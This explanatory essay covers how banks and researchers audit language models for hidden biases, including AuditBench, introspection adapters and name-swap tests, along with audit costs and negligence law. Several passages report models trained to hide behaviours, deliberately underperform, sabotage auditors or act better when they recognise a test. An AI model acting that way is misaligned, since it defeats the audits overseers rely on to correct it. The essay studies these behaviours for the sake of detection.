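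AI agents can play the same game repeatedly because they start afresh each time, whereas people know the answer after the first round. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* describes an agent that won the game in 13% of its runs. It had interpretability tools and could search the training data, and both were key. The agent tended to fix on its first ideas, and when the researchers pooled findings from many runs, the rate rose to 42%. Ten independent runs with a 13% chance each would include at least one success about 75% of the time, but somebody would still have to recognise it among the failures. Anthropic also developed the agent on this game, so its success rate elsewhere could be lower.

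### Fifty-six more models

A single model is a narrow test, so Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 for *AuditBench* by training each of 14 hidden behaviours into Llama 3.3 70B in four different ways. The behaviours include subtly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions and giving only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic. An agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5 investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. It could make ten guesses, and one correct guess counted as success.

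| What the agent had besides ordinary chat | Access | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Outside | 35.5% |
| Many plain texts for the model to continue | Outside | 58.0% |
| Many prompts that make the model write the user's next message | Outside | 53.2% |
| Many answers whose first words are fixed in advance | Outside | 51.6% |
| Reports from another automated auditor, Petri | Outside | 30.9% |
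| A direction for honesty, added to the activations | Inside | 22.3% |

For the three best tools, a second language model wrote the many varied prompts. When the agent had to write them itself, the same techniques gave no advantage over ordinary chat. The honesty direction did harm because it made models confess to faults they didn't have, and the agent investigated those false confessions.

Inside tools sometimes helped. With models that had learned their behaviour from invented documents and received the weaker of two kinds of secrecy training, the five inside tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. The agent found a hidden scepticism about AI regulation in one of 16 runs with chat alone, eight with sparse autoencoders, and 15 with two of the outside tools. With models that had received the stronger secrecy training, the inside tools lowered the success rate by an average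 of between 3 and 4 points.

The hardest models to audit had learned from example conversations and had the stronger secrecy training. No tool improved on ordinary chat by more than 2.1 points on these models. A bias that arises in ordinary training is probably more like the biases in these models than those in models that learned from documents, because no text describes it. But the model hasn't been trained to hide it, which should make it easier to find. We can't tell from AuditBench which of these two factors matters more.

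*Introspection Adapters* (Shenoy, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes a LoRA add-on that makes a model report its own hidden behaviour. The researchers fine-tuned hundreds of copies of one model, each with a known behaviour, and then trained a single add-on that leads all the copies to report theirs. Their agent succeeded on 59% of AuditBench. They report 53% for the next-best tool, but compared with the 58.0% reported by Sheshadri and colleagues, the lead is only about one percentage point.

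In a replica of the reward-pleasing model, the add-on revealed 16 of the 52 biases, compared with two without it, but never the overall aim. It was also much less effective for behaviours that a model already had when the add-on's training began. In tests of two such behaviours, 8% and 10% of answers described them, compared with 22% and 26% when the behaviour came later. A loan model's biases from ordinary training are among the earlier behaviours, which the add-on reveals less often.

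Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, report that a person working with an automated auditor identified all three models that Anthropic had trained to sabotage it, and flagged neither of two harmless ones. Anthropic had not trained the saboteurs to conceal what they were doing. In a game that AISI published in December 2025, some models deliberately did badly on tests of ability. Shenoy and colleagues report that none of ten detection methods could reliably identify these models, whether the methods examined their inner workings or their outputs. Their own add-on reported deliberate underperformance in 33.0% of these models' answers, but also in 15.8% of answers from models that weren't holding back.

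Karvonen and colleagues offer a good explanation for why tools that examine a model's internals help in some of these games but not with natural behaviour. Narrow fine-tuning often leaves something in the activations that is unrelated to the conversation, such as a secret word that appears nowhere in the prompt, and an auditor can look for it. But the cause of a natural bias is already in the prompt. If a model reads about a temple while deciding on a loan, finding "temple" in its activations doesn't tell an auditor whether the temple affected the decision.

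### What reading adds to testing

A cause that a model mentions in its chain of thought is worth testing. If the applicant's temple comes up, for example, the bank learns from a single answer about a feature it might never have thought to test. The bank learns much less if the temple doesn't come up, because models leave out many of the hints that influence them.

Activations can help establish what a bias is about, as they did for the gap between Howard and Georgetown in the hiring experiments. They may also be the only evidence when nobody can make a clean contrastive pair, for example when researchers want to know whether a model behaved well because it classified the situation as a likely test. But in those cases, nobody can easily check whether the tool used to interpret the activations is right.

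Whether a model has a bias depends on its outputs. If the activations contain a strong direction for religion but swapping the temple for the library never changes the approval rate for any kind of applicant, the model has no bias about that swap. The model is biased if the swap does shift its decisions, however reasonable its written explanations sound. The Sacramento experiment also relied on behaviour, since the model's answer confirmed what the feature represented.

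A bank that rents a closed model can't read its activations and may see only a summary of its reasoning, but it can still send the model pairs of letters. It may not be able to use all the outside tools that did well in AuditBench, because having the model continue plain text requires a prompt without the usual chat format, and providers of closed models often don't allow that. The provider has full access, so it could run both kinds of audit before release and publish the measured effects so that customers can repeat the comparisons on their own applications.

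## When does a comparison mislead?

Testing a model on a thousand pairs of letters can show whether its decisions differ between the two versions, but not what causes the difference or whether it will also appear with real customers. A bank that repeats a provider's published comparisons may get the same numbers and still draw the wrong conclusion from them.

### What else a name gives away

Suppose the bank changes "Jake" to "DaQuan" and approvals fall. Race could explain the drop, but so could the level of education the name suggests, which is a confound, meaning something else that changed together with race. For *How Black Are Lakisha and Jamal?*, Gaddis (2017) used New York birth records to choose names for a survey. Black mothers had 91.8% of the children named DaQuan and 92.1% of those named Jabari, so the two names signal race almost equally well. But only 12.8% of the mothers who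 chose DaQuan had been to college, compared with 56.8% of those who chose Jabari.

Gaddis asked 7,881 Americans which race they associated with different names. Respondents identified a Black name as Black 91.8% of the time if it was typically chosen by mothers in the least educated quarter, and 59.5% of the time if it was typically chosen by mothers in the most educated quarter. They identified a Black first name as Black 82.5% of the time when it appeared with a Black surname, and 66.5% of the time when it appeared with a white one.

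Names like DaQuan signal race clearly, but they also signal class. Names popular with educated Black mothers signal class less, but many readers don't recognize them as Black names. If a loan officer marks down applicants he believes to be Black by 5 percentage points, but mistakes 40% of the Black names for white ones, the measured gap is only 3 points. Gaddis describes three résumé experiments on for-profit colleges that ran at about the same time and in many of the same cities, but reached different results on racial discrimination. The one that found no discrimination had given its Black applicants ordinary first names and relied on their surnames to signal race.

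Stating the applicant's education doesn't fully stop the name from signaling social class. In *Racially Distinctive Names Signal Both Race/Ethnicity and Social Class*, Crabtree, Gaddis and colleagues (2022) told participants a named person's degree and asked for the person's social class. Participants still placed Black names lower than white ones. An Ivy League degree narrowed the gap but didn't close it.

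Those were surveys of people, but language models learn from what people write. In *AgentFairBench*, Morla, Bellibatlu and colleagues (2026) checked the names in their own test and found that perceived status followed race there too. Names can also suggest age, and every model tested in *Name-Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) leaned towards names associated with older people, as well as towards female, popular and stereotypically white ones. None of this proves that class or age explains a given gap in approvals. According to *Status Association Does Not Reliably Predict Decision Leakage* (2026), a model can link a surname with an elite university without using that link in its decisions.

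### Several signals of the same trait

The bank can separate race from class by making them point in opposite directions. It first compares DaQuan with Jake, a name that Gaddis lists as typical of more educated white mothers. Then it compares Jabari with Irvin, which is typical of less educated ones. If the two influences simply add up, then

first gap = race + class, and second gap = race − class.

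Half the sum of the gaps is the effect of race, and half the difference is the effect of class. If the gaps were 5 points and 1 point, the effect of race would be 3 points and the effect of class 2. This assumes that the names in both comparisons are equally far apart in class. The bank should check that beforehand by asking the model about the names. Crabtree and colleagues recommend such pretests for experiments on people.

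It also helps to signal gender in different ways, because a pronoun doesn't suggest a social class and an alumni group doesn't suggest an age. In hiring experiments by Arcuschin and colleagues, Claude Sonnet 4 favoured women under four different edits, by between 2.8 and 5.1 points. The direction is clear, but the estimates vary too much to treat any one of them as the size of the model's gender bias.

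Different signals of a user's group often show bias in different directions. *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias* (2026) compared several such signals, including dialect and explicit statements. The experiment used 14.8 million prompts, according to *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026). For each model and task, the researchers used the direction that most signals showed as the reference. A test with a single signal contradicted that reference in 32.4% of cases for race and 22.6% for gender.

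Those percentages are hard to interpret without a baseline. If each signal's direction were a coin toss, a signal would contradict the majority 25% of the time with three signals and 31% with five. So some of the disagreement may come from tasks where the model has no real preference between the groups. But the researchers also found reversals too large to be noise, and a bank that tests only names should worry about those.

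Comparing many names can also make noise look like bias. Morla and colleagues gave models the same profile under names from six groups, such as Black women and white men, and measured the range between the highest and lowest score. To estimate the noise, they ran one version twice and took the difference. In an early draft, the range was about 2.4 times the noise, which they interpreted as substantial bias. But six random draws spread out more than two do on average. For scores that follow a bell curve, the expected range is 2.53 standard deviations for six draws and 1.13 for two, so the ratio would be about 2.25 even if the names had no effect.

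To make the comparison fair, the team used the range of scores from six runs of an identical profile. They also shuffled the group labels to see how often chance alone produced such a consistent order. After these corrections, only a small effect in hiring remained, with white men's names scoring lowest in every case.

Even sound tests can differ on which model is most biased. *Bias Audits Detect Bias but Disagree on Ranking* (2026) applied ten audit tools to ten leading models. Every tool that could tell the models apart on social class detected bias, but the tools ranked the models differently. Agreement between the rankings was 0.10 on a scale from 0 (none) to 1 (complete), a level that random rankings would often reach. The result for gender was similar. A bank choosing between two models therefore can't rely on someone else's ranking.

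### Can anyone switch race?

In a 1984 *Saturday Night Live* sketch, the comedian Eddie Murphy puts on make-up to pass as a white man and goes to a bank, where a white loan officer gives him money even though he has no collateral. The legal scholar Issa Kohler-Hausmann refers to the sketch in the title of her 2019 article, *Eddie Murphy and the Dangers of Counterfactual Causal Thinking About Detecting Racial Discrimination*. She argues that researchers treat race much like Murphy's make-up, as something they can put on a person or take off while everything else stays the same.

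By the usual definition, a decision is discriminatory if it would have been different had the same person been of another race. This assumes that race can be separated from the rest of the person. Kohler-Hausmann argues that it can't, because race is a social category. Being Black in America means having a social position made up of history, expectations and treatment, including where people live and how schools and employers respond to them. If we hold all of that fixed and change only the skin colour or the name, we don't change the person's race, only a mark that has meaning because of the things we held fixed.

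Kohler-Hausmann and the philosopher Lily Hu made a similar argument about sex in *What's Sex Got to Do with Fair Machine Learning?* (2020). Causal diagrams often draw an arrow from sex to a choice such as university department, as if sex were separate from that choice and caused it. If such patterns are part of what makes up the social category, sex can't be treated as a separate cause of them. As a rough analogy, nobody can ask how a chess game would have gone if a bishop had been a rook but had still moved diagonally, because the way it moves is what makes it a bishop.

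The philosopher Naftali Weinberger replied in *Signal Manipulation and the Causal Analysis of Racial Discrimination* (2022) that these experiments don't need to change anyone's race. Researchers change a signal of race, such as the name on a résumé, and observe how the decision-maker responds. They can change the name and keep every other word the same, regardless of what race is. Morla and colleagues describe their own test this way, as a change to a surface proxy, and make no claim about what would happen if a person's race were different.

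Comparing inputs shows cause more clearly for a neural network than for an employer. An employer might meet the applicant later, but a loan model receives only the text, so only the text can differ between two applications. If approvals fall when Emily is changed to Lakisha, the name caused the fall, and we can establish this without a theory of race.

Calling the result racial discrimination requires a theory of which names signal race and whether their association with class is a confound. Crabtree and colleagues describe two views. In the first, class is a nuisance that a cleaner experiment would remove. In the second, assuming that Black applicants are poor is one way racial discrimination works, so removing class would hide part of what the researchers wanted to measure. A bank could reasonably report both the effect of a typical Black name, which is what customers with those names face,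 and the effect with class balanced.

Kohler-Hausmann's objection also explains why finding no bias in a name-swap test can be falsely reassuring. Suppose a model rejects everyone from one postcode, where 40% of the Black applicants and 5% of the white applicants live, and approves everyone else. The approval rate for Black applicants is then 35 points lower, but changing the names never changes a decision because the test holds the postcode fixed. Swapping names can't answer whether the model may use the postcode, which is a question about fairness and the law. The bank can at least test the effect of the postcode separately and compare approval rates for actual Black and white applicants.

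### A cat in elephant skin

Some experiments put two features in conflict to see which one determines a network's answer. In a well-known example, *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018) studied convolutional networks (CNNs), which scan an image with small filters. The networks had learned to name objects using ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs.

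The researchers had first tried silhouettes and line drawings, which contain shape but little texture. The networks did badly on them, but perhaps only because they had never seen a drawing. So the researchers used a program that repaints one picture in the style of another to make 1,280 images, such as a cat with the skin of an elephant. People and networks sorted each image into one of 16 categories. Among answers that matched either the shape or the texture, people chose the shape 95.9% of the time, while ResNet-50, a standard network, chose it 22.1% of the time. It called the cat an elephant, for example. After training on photographs repainted in the style of random paintings, the same type of network chose the shape 81% of the time, so the preference for texture came largely from the training data.

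In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) argue that the comparison between shape and texture was unfair. Repainting the images spread the texture over the background as well as the object, and the texture often contained bits of shape. The human participants answered by clicking on outline icons, which may have biased them towards shape.

Burgert and colleagues instead took ordinary photographs and weakened one feature at a time. They smoothed away texture with a filter that kept the edges. They disrupted shape by cutting the picture into a grid and shuffling the squares. A 3 × 3 grid breaks up the overall outline, and a 6 × 6 grid also breaks up smaller parts. The table shows the percentage of the original accuracy that remained. CLIP is a network trained on pictures with captions.

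| | Texture smoothed | Shuffled 3 × 3 | Shuffled 6 × 6 | Colour removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 97.9 | 96.5 | 76.3 | 99.9 |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 79.5 | 83.2 | 27.6 | 92.4 |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 86.7 | 94.3 | 61.8 | 94.8 |
| CLIP | 94.9 | 95.9 | 75.8 | 98.4 |

ResNet-50 performed fairly well without texture, but its performance collapsed without the small shapes. The pattern also depended on the task, since networks trained on aerial and satellite images relied more on texture.

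Both results can be true, because a network can favour one feature when two conflict without depending on it. For example, a network might give an animal 3 points for matching texture and 2 for matching shape, then name the animal with the most points if it has at least 2. For the cat in elephant skin, "elephant" gets 3 points and "cat" gets 2, so the network follows the texture, as it would in any such conflict. But if we remove the texture from a normal photograph of a cat, the shape still earns 2 points and the network still answers "cat". If we raised the minimum to 3 points, the network would make the same choice in the conflict but could no longer recognise anything without texture.

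The score used for the conflict images also hides how often a network gets the shape or the texture right. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, point out that a network which gets the shape right in 8% of images and the texture in 2% has the same score as one with 80% and 20%. When they let CNNs choose from all their usual categories, the answer matched the shape in only 4% of the conflict images and the texture in 21%. About three quarters of the answers matched neither, so the well-known preference for texture describes only a minority of them.

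Removing features has its own weakness. Accuracy may drop because the network depended on the feature or because the edit did more damage to the picture, and there is no obvious way to say how much shuffling equals how much smoothing. Jiang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Shape and Texture Reliance with Category-Separability-Calibrated Suppression*, propose a common scale. They calculate J, the spread between categories divided by the spread within them, from simple measurements of the images, and define

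damage = 1 − J(edited images) / J(original images).

At equal damage, all five CNNs they tested lost more accuracy from blurring than from distorting the shape, which puts texture back in front.

That doesn't settle the dispute either, because Jiang and colleagues also changed the edits. They warped the pictures instead of shuffling them, and their blur softened edges too. In a pilot test at fixed settings, before any matching by damage, four of their five networks already lost more from the blur than from the warping, so the choice of edits may explain part of the reversal. The finding that these CNNs follow texture when it conflicts with shape has held up better than any claim about what they depend on in normal photographs.

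The same distinction matters for hiring, where the models Rozado tested favoured women in direct choices but hardly at all in separate ratings. A small preference can decide every choice between otherwise equal candidates while barely changing the rating each gets alone. Loan applicants don't normally compete in pairs, so a bank that tested its model by making it choose between two of them would measure how it behaves in a situation its customers rarely face.

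### Answers that should differ

A doctor who hears about sudden abdominal pain should consider pregnancy if the patient is a 30-year-old woman, but doesn't need to if the patient is a man. A medical model that does the same is biased in the descriptive sense, and this bias is good. If testers treated every difference as a fault to fix, they would make the model's medical advice worse.

In *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance*, Demir, Shen and colleagues (2026) try to separate the two kinds of case in advance. They built 2,582 pairs of prompts that differ only in whether they mention a man or a woman, or a Black or a white person. GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, then labelled each pair according to a policy developed with experts.

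| Label | Pairs | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The answers should match | 1,737 | Cooking instructions |
| The answers should differ | 379 | Notable female or male filmmakers |
| Either is acceptable | 466 | Advice before a blind date |

Even among the 1,144 pairs from a collection of health questions, 77% got the first label and only 8% the second. Medicine is a good reason to allow exceptions, but most medical questions don't qualify. Demir and colleagues admit that the labels involve judgements that others could dispute. For example, someone who thinks savings advice should mention racial gaps in wealth would label some pairs differently.

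The researchers then trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, by the usual method, with a reward model scoring its answers. This made its answers more helpful and more biased. One cause was that the reward model gave higher scores to answers written for the group mentioned in the question, so training led the model to tailor its answers. The reward model also often gave an identical answer a higher score if the question mentioned a white person (69.0% of comparisons) or a man (73.8%). A fixed bonus like that does no harm, because training compares only answers to the same question.

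The most successful remedy adds a penalty. Let x be the question about a woman and x′ the same question about a man. The model writes 16 answers to each, and a program rewrites the answers about the man so that they refer to a woman. The reward model scores both sets as answers to x, which gives

gap = average score of the answers to x − average score of the rewritten answers to x′.

Training penalises the square of this gap and the corresponding gap for x′. Both averages are for the same question, so a fixed bonus for one group cancels out. Harmless differences in wording are not penalised as long as the answers are equally good.

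In a further experiment, Demir and colleagues applied the penalty only to pairs whose answers should match, and trained on the other kinds of prompt as usual. Where answers should match, AI judges found them more consistent than after ordinary training. Where answers should differ, their quality stayed near its starting level, whereas ordinary training lowered it. But on a separate test of yes-or-no decisions, the bias grew as much as it did without the penalty. The model also got fewer questions right where the law or the facts call for different treatment. So it learned part of the distinction between cases that should be treated alike and cases that should not. The experiment covers one model with 4 billion weights, and the AI judges agreed with each other only moderately beyond chance.

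A simpler remedy worked well for yes-or-no decisions but failed on other tasks. It pushed the model to give each next word the same probability in both versions. When asked about the role of a male change management executive, the resulting model listed ordinary duties and added that gender doesn't matter. When asked about a female executive, it listed "Gender Expertise" among the duties and described women as having stronger empathy. A bank that compares only approvals would miss such differences in the letters its model writes to customers.

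### Odd letters and models that notice

The loan applicant whose religion swayed Claude Sonnet 4 was named Miguel Garcia, and the added sentence identified him as Hindu. Arcuschin and colleagues acknowledge that their program sometimes produces such unlikely combinations. Only one of the two letters contains the unlikely combination, so a model might respond to that rather than to the religion. The bank can check by testing the names Garcia and Patel, each with a Hindu and a Catholic affiliation. If Hindu applicants do better under both names, the unlikely combination is a poor explanation.

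A model may also refuse to answer. In the comparison of ten audit tools, Claude refused 83% of the hiring questions about age but 8% of those about social class. If a tester drops the refusals, the measured age bias covers only the remaining 17%, which may be the least sensitive cases. It is safer to count a refusal as an outcome and check whether it is more common for one version of the question.

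Models can often distinguish tests from real use. In 2025 Joe Needham and colleagues asked language models to classify transcripts as one or the other. Gemini 2.5 Pro reached an AUC of 0.83, compared with 0.92 for people. If a model identifies both letters of a pair as tests equally often, this can hide a difference between them but can't create one. Suppose a model favours one group by 4 points with real customers but treats both groups equally whenever it identifies a letter as a test. If it identifies both letters in half of the pairs, the bank measures a bias of 2 points and needs about four times as many pairs to detect it.

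It is much less clear whether this happens with bias. Karvonen and Marks found larger gaps with realistic prompts, which fits the idea, but their experiment varied how realistic the prompts were, not whether the model recognised a test. When Anthropic weakened the activations linked to recognising a test in Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, the model misbehaved somewhat more in some tests. This is better evidence that recognition matters, but the tests covered misconduct such as deception, and a 3-point shift in loan approvals may not respond in the same way.

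An experimenter could tell the model in half of the pairs that the applications are part of an audit, then compare the effect sizes. A smaller effect in that half would show that the model is fairer when told about an audit, though this is a stronger hint than any it would detect on its own. In its own tests, the bank can avoid most of the problem by copying real applications as they arrive, changing one sentence in each copy, and sending the copies through the same system as the originals. Little besides the changed sentence could then reveal the test to the model.

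## What does it cost to look for biases before deployment, and who should pay?

Sending one more altered application to a language model costs a fraction of a cent. A search for biases nobody has thought of takes hundreds of thousands of altered applications, plus people to judge the results, so the cost of a search depends mainly on how much the bank wants to rule out.

### The price of one search

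Arcuschin and colleagues spent $5,043, at January 2026 prices, on searching seven models for biases in hiring, loans and university admissions.

| What they paid for | Requests | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Guessing which features might matter | 90 | $1 |
| Writing altered applications | 982,852 | $1,247 |
| Checking the quality of the pairs | 55,600 | $111 |
| The tested models' decisions on the pairs | 2,289,956 | $3,512 |
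| Checking which features the models cite | 449,400 | $108 |
| Everything else | 122,849 | $65 |

Generating the tested models' decisions accounted for about 70% of the cost, mostly because three models were expensive. Claude Sonnet 4 cost $1,487, almost fifty times as much as Gemma 3 12B at $31. The researchers estimate they would have paid about $7,500 if they hadn't stopped hopeless tests early.

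They found 52 biases, at about $97 each. Counting each kind of bias once per model and task leaves 30, at $168 each. Price per bias is an odd measure of a search's value. If developers removed every bias from their models, a search would cost the same and find nothing, but the bank would still learn what it wanted to know.

For a new task with 1,000 applications and 100 features, Arcuschin and colleagues expect to pay $80 to $200 to prepare the pairs and $10 to $350 to test each model. A bank with one model would therefore pay $90 to $550 for one search. Because one search can miss a bias that another finds, the bank might run three, which would cost up to $1,650. Some of these prices include a 50% discount that providers give for requests that can wait, and a bank that tests through its live system may have to pay the full rate.

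### How the price grows

Testing one feature that the bank already has in mind is very cheap. Judging by how much text Claude Sonnet 4 processed, each of its decisions cost a little under half a cent. The thousand pairs about the temple and the library took two decisions each, so they cost about $10.

Testing 100 features on 1,000 applications, each in two versions, takes 200,000 decisions and costs about $1,000 if no test stops early. The bank may also want to know whether a bias depends on the rest of the application, as the landline bias in the made-up loan network depends on income. Suppose it picks ten yes-or-no details, such as whether the applicant owns a home or is self-employed, and tests every feature in every combination of them. Ten details combine in 2^10 = 1,024 ways, so the bank would need about 205 million decisions instead of 200,000.

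Two features may also matter only when they occur together. A hundred features form 100 × 99 / 2 = 4,950 pairs, and testing each pair requires four versions of every application: one with neither feature, two with one feature each, and one with both.

| What the bank tests on 1,000 applications | Decisions | Cost at half a cent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 feature | 2,000 | $10 |
| 100 features, one at a time | 200,000 | $1,000 |
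| 100 features, two at a time | 19.8 million | $99,000 |
| 100 features in every combination of ten details | 204.8 million | $1 million |
| 100 features, three at a time | 1.3 billion | $6.5 million |

Nobody can check every possible letter, and the table shows how soon even a modest version of that ambition becomes unaffordable.

Random sampling avoids most of the expense. If the bank sets the ten details at random in each application, about half the applicants will be homeowners, and it can compare the bias among homeowners with the bias among everyone else without sending another letter. The comparison is less precise because it subtracts one difference from another, each based on half the data. Detecting a gap of 3 percentage points between homeowners and others takes four times as many pairs as detecting an overall bias of 3 points. With 100 features and ten details, the bank would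 need roughly 10,600 pairs per feature and $10,600 in decisions, assuming that the model decides differently in 10% of pairs.

A bias confined to a single combination of the ten details would still go undetected, since only about ten of those 10,600 pairs would have that combination. Such a bias affects few customers unless the combination is common, and the bank can test the common combinations separately.

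### Staff time

None of these sums includes staff time. Someone has to connect the search to the loan system and read the pairs behind each suspicious result. Arcuschin and colleagues' automatic quality check came within one rating point of human reviewers 80% of the time, so some flawed comparisons get through. The researchers also leave the user to decide whether a bias is harmful or reasonable.

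Suppose the bank pays $100 an hour for labor. An engineer needs 80 hours to set up the search, and a credit specialist and a lawyer together need 60 hours to review what it finds. With $1,000 for computing, the first audit costs $15,000. Each time the provider releases a new version of the model, the bank sends the same pairs again for another $1,000 and spends 20 hours on the changes. With four updates, the first year costs $27,000, including $5,000 for computing. These figures are invented, but computing would still cost less than labor under most plausible assumptions.

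Small organisations find it hardest to spare the staff time. For *Machine Learning Practices Outside Big Tech* (2021), Aspen Hopkins and Serena Booth interviewed 17 people from organisations such as start-ups, companies outside the technology industry and public bodies. These organisations had limited resources and no in-house research team, and a failure was more likely to end them. Some of the work has become far cheaper since then, though people still have to do the judging. In Arcuschin and colleagues' search, GPT-4.1-mini wrote all the altered applications for $1,247. A person spending one minute on each would have needed more than eight years of full-time work.

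Good cost figures are hard to find. Writing for the US Chamber of Commerce, Crenshaw (2026) complains in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* that Colorado's officials published no quantitative analysis of what their new AI rules would cost businesses. The Chamber lobbies for businesses and has an interest in high estimates, but the complaint is fair. Without such figures, nobody can say whether a rule that a large bank could easily afford would keep a credit union from using the technology at all.

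### Four million real applications

An audit that counts a model's real decisions seems cheaper because it needs no extra requests to the model. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, a Stanford-led study (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026), shows how much such an audit can miss. It analysed 4,197,168 job applications that one company, pymetrics, had screened for 156 employers between 2018 and 2022. Applicants played online games designed to measure traits such as willingness to take risks. For each employer, pymetrics trained a model to pick out applicants who played like at least 50 of the employer's current staff in that role. These were simple scoring models, not chatbots, but an auditor of a chatbot has to make the same choice about how to count decisions.

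American regulators use the four-fifths rule, under which a hiring procedure has adverse impact on a group if it selects the group at less than 80% of the rate of the most selected group and the difference is statistically significant. Researchers at pymetrics had already pooled the company's recommendations and found nothing that would prompt an investigation. Bommasani and colleagues pooled the data and got the same result, then looked at each position separately.

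| | Black applicants | Asian applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Recommended, all positions pooled | 52.5% | 53.3% |
| As a share of the white rate (58.3%) | 90% | 91% |
| Positions with adverse impact on the group | 10.6% | 5.3% |
| The group's applications that went to those positions | 25.9% | 14.7% |
| Extra recommendations at the most selected group's rate | 11,513 | 29,320 |

The percentages of positions already allow for the number of positions tested. Without that correction, the figure for Black applicants would be 17.6%.

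Stanford HAI's *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection* attributes the discrepancy to opposite patterns in different jobs that cancel out in the average, as the gender gaps did in the Bocconi study. Dilution probably mattered more than cancellation in the real data. Only 0.5% of positions had adverse impact on white applicants, and most positions had no large gap, so pooling hid the large gaps in the others. Grouping the positions by occupation also hid nearly all of the adverse impact.

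This kind of audit measures something different from a contrastive test. Bommasani and colleagues compared different people, who may have played the games differently, so their results can't show which feature of the play caused a gap. A contrastive test with swapped names would have found no bias, because the models scored only the games and received no names. The company had also tried to remove bias from each model before using it. Something in the games still carried information about race, or about things that differ between racial groups, and only the outcomes revealed it.

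About 60% of applicants in the study hadn't stated their race, and the researchers left out positions where fewer than 30 applicants had. They had no independent measure of how good the applicants were. They also can't say whether human recruiters would have treated the same applicants more equally, so the data don't support Stanford HAI's remark that these tools increase racial bias.

No single employer could have discovered some of the harm from its own records, but pymetrics had all the data it needed to find it. Of the people who applied for ten positions, 4% got no recommendation for any of them, more than would be expected if the decisions had been independent. At least 42 models served more than one company, so a rejection by one could mean automatic rejection by another. Because the models always give the same score for the same gameplay, the researchers could run 939 applicants through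 495 models to simulate applying for every position. Every applicant got at least 52 recommendations. But to bring the chance of getting none below 0.1%, applicants would have had to apply for about 25 positions, compared with 10 if the decisions had been independent.

### When is it careless not to test?

In 1947 the American judge Learned Hand had to decide whether a barge's owner was partly to blame for its sinking. The barge had broken loose in New York Harbor while the man who looked after it had been ashore for 21 hours. Hand reasoned that an owner should take a precaution if

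B < P × L,

where B is the burden of the precaution, P the probability of an accident without it, and L the loss the accident would cause. Lawyers call this the Hand formula.

For the bank, B is $27,000, the price of a year of audits. Suppose it receives 20,000 applications a year, 4,000 of them from a group whose approval rate a hidden bias would lower by 3 percentage points. The bias would then deny loans to 120 people. If each of them loses $2,000 by borrowing elsewhere at a higher rate, L is $240,000. If P, the chance that the model has such a bias and the audits would catch it, is one in five, P × L is $48,000. That is more than B, so the bank is careless if it skips the audits.

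A credit union a tenth of the bank's size would wrongly refuse only 12 people, and its P × L would be $4,800, so the formula would let it skip the $27,000 audit. But if 500 such credit unions use the same model, their expected losses add up to $2.4 million, and the model's provider could prevent much of that with one audit. Once the bank has tested 100 features separately, testing them two at a time costs another $99,000 in decisions alone, so the formula would require this only if it prevented at least that much expected harm.

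The formula measures only money, which is a weakness here. People who borrow small sums lose fewer dollars when a bank refuses them, so the formula makes a bias against poor applicants seem less worth looking for. Many people would also say that no saving on audits can make up for refusing someone because of their religion. American discrimination law partly reflects this view. Bommasani and colleagues note that adverse impact can be enough to start an investigation, though it doesn't by itself make the employer's conduct illegal. A 2025 executive order has put this approach in doubt.

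### Is a bias foreseeable if a test would have found it?

Courts usually find someone negligent only for harm that a reasonable person in the same position would have foreseen. A developer can truthfully say that nobody at the company expected its model to react to religion, but another of Hand's cases, from 1932, suggests that this is a weak excuse. Two tugs had each lost a barge in a storm off New Jersey. Their crews missed the storm warning because the owner hadn't equipped the tugs with working radio receivers. Few tug companies supplied receivers then, but Hand's court held the owner liable, reasoning that a whole industry can be too slow to adopt a cheap and useful device.

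Testing a model on 1,000 pairs of inputs costs only ten dollars. Studies have repeatedly found religious, racial and gender biases in language models, so a developer who sells a model for lending knows that it probably has some such bias, even without knowing which groups it favors.

The developer's best reply is that the test that would have caught the problem is obvious only after a scandal. Beforehand, it was one of hundreds of possible tests, so the fair cost to consider is that of the whole search. That is right, and it means a bias was foreseeable if a search the developer could reasonably afford would probably have found it. A bias about religion easily meets this standard, because any competent list of tests includes religion. A reward model's bias toward three spaces between words probably would not have met it before anyone published a method that could find it. The bias about ethnic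 minorities in Gemma 3 12B turned up in two of five runs, so it is a borderline case for a developer who runs the search once, but five runs would probably find it.

By this standard, the same bias can be unforeseeable in 2020 and foreseeable in 2026, because searching for it has become cheaper. Developers may find that unsettling, but the law already treats other precautions this way. For example, nobody blames a ship's captain in 1880 for having no radio, because ship radios did not yet exist.

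The developer can also object that testing creates evidence against it. A company that finds a bias and takes six months to fix it has documented its own fault, while a competitor that never looked can plead ignorance. Bommasani and colleagues have a similar worry, that their results may discourage other vendors from sharing data. This real incentive not to test is a reason to change what courts and regulators punish. Ignorance would no longer be an advantage if they treated a failure to look at least as severely as a documented bias that the company was working to fix.

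### Dividing the bill

A provider of a general-purpose model can fairly say it doesn't know how the bank will use the model. Karvonen and Marks's hiring experiments showed that a bias can depend on details in the prompt, so a provider's test on its own prompts can't replace the bank's. The bank should pay for testing its own system because it chooses the prompt, has the applications, and earns money from the loans.

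The provider should pay for the work it can do more cheaply than all its customers combined. The legal scholar Guido Calabresi developed this idea in *The Costs of Accidents* (1970). The provider can test common uses such as lending and hiring before each release, publish the effect sizes, and tell customers in advance when a model will change. If only the customers test, 500 credit unions will each pay for nearly the same search or, more likely, none of them will do it.

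A trade association or a regulator could lower the cost further by preparing the pairs. Arcuschin and colleagues spent $1,364 on preparation for three tasks and reused the material for all seven models. A credit union given ready-made loan pairs would pay only for its model's decisions and for someone to read the results. Whoever prepares the pairs would have to keep some of them secret, because a developer could otherwise train its model to do well on just the published ones.

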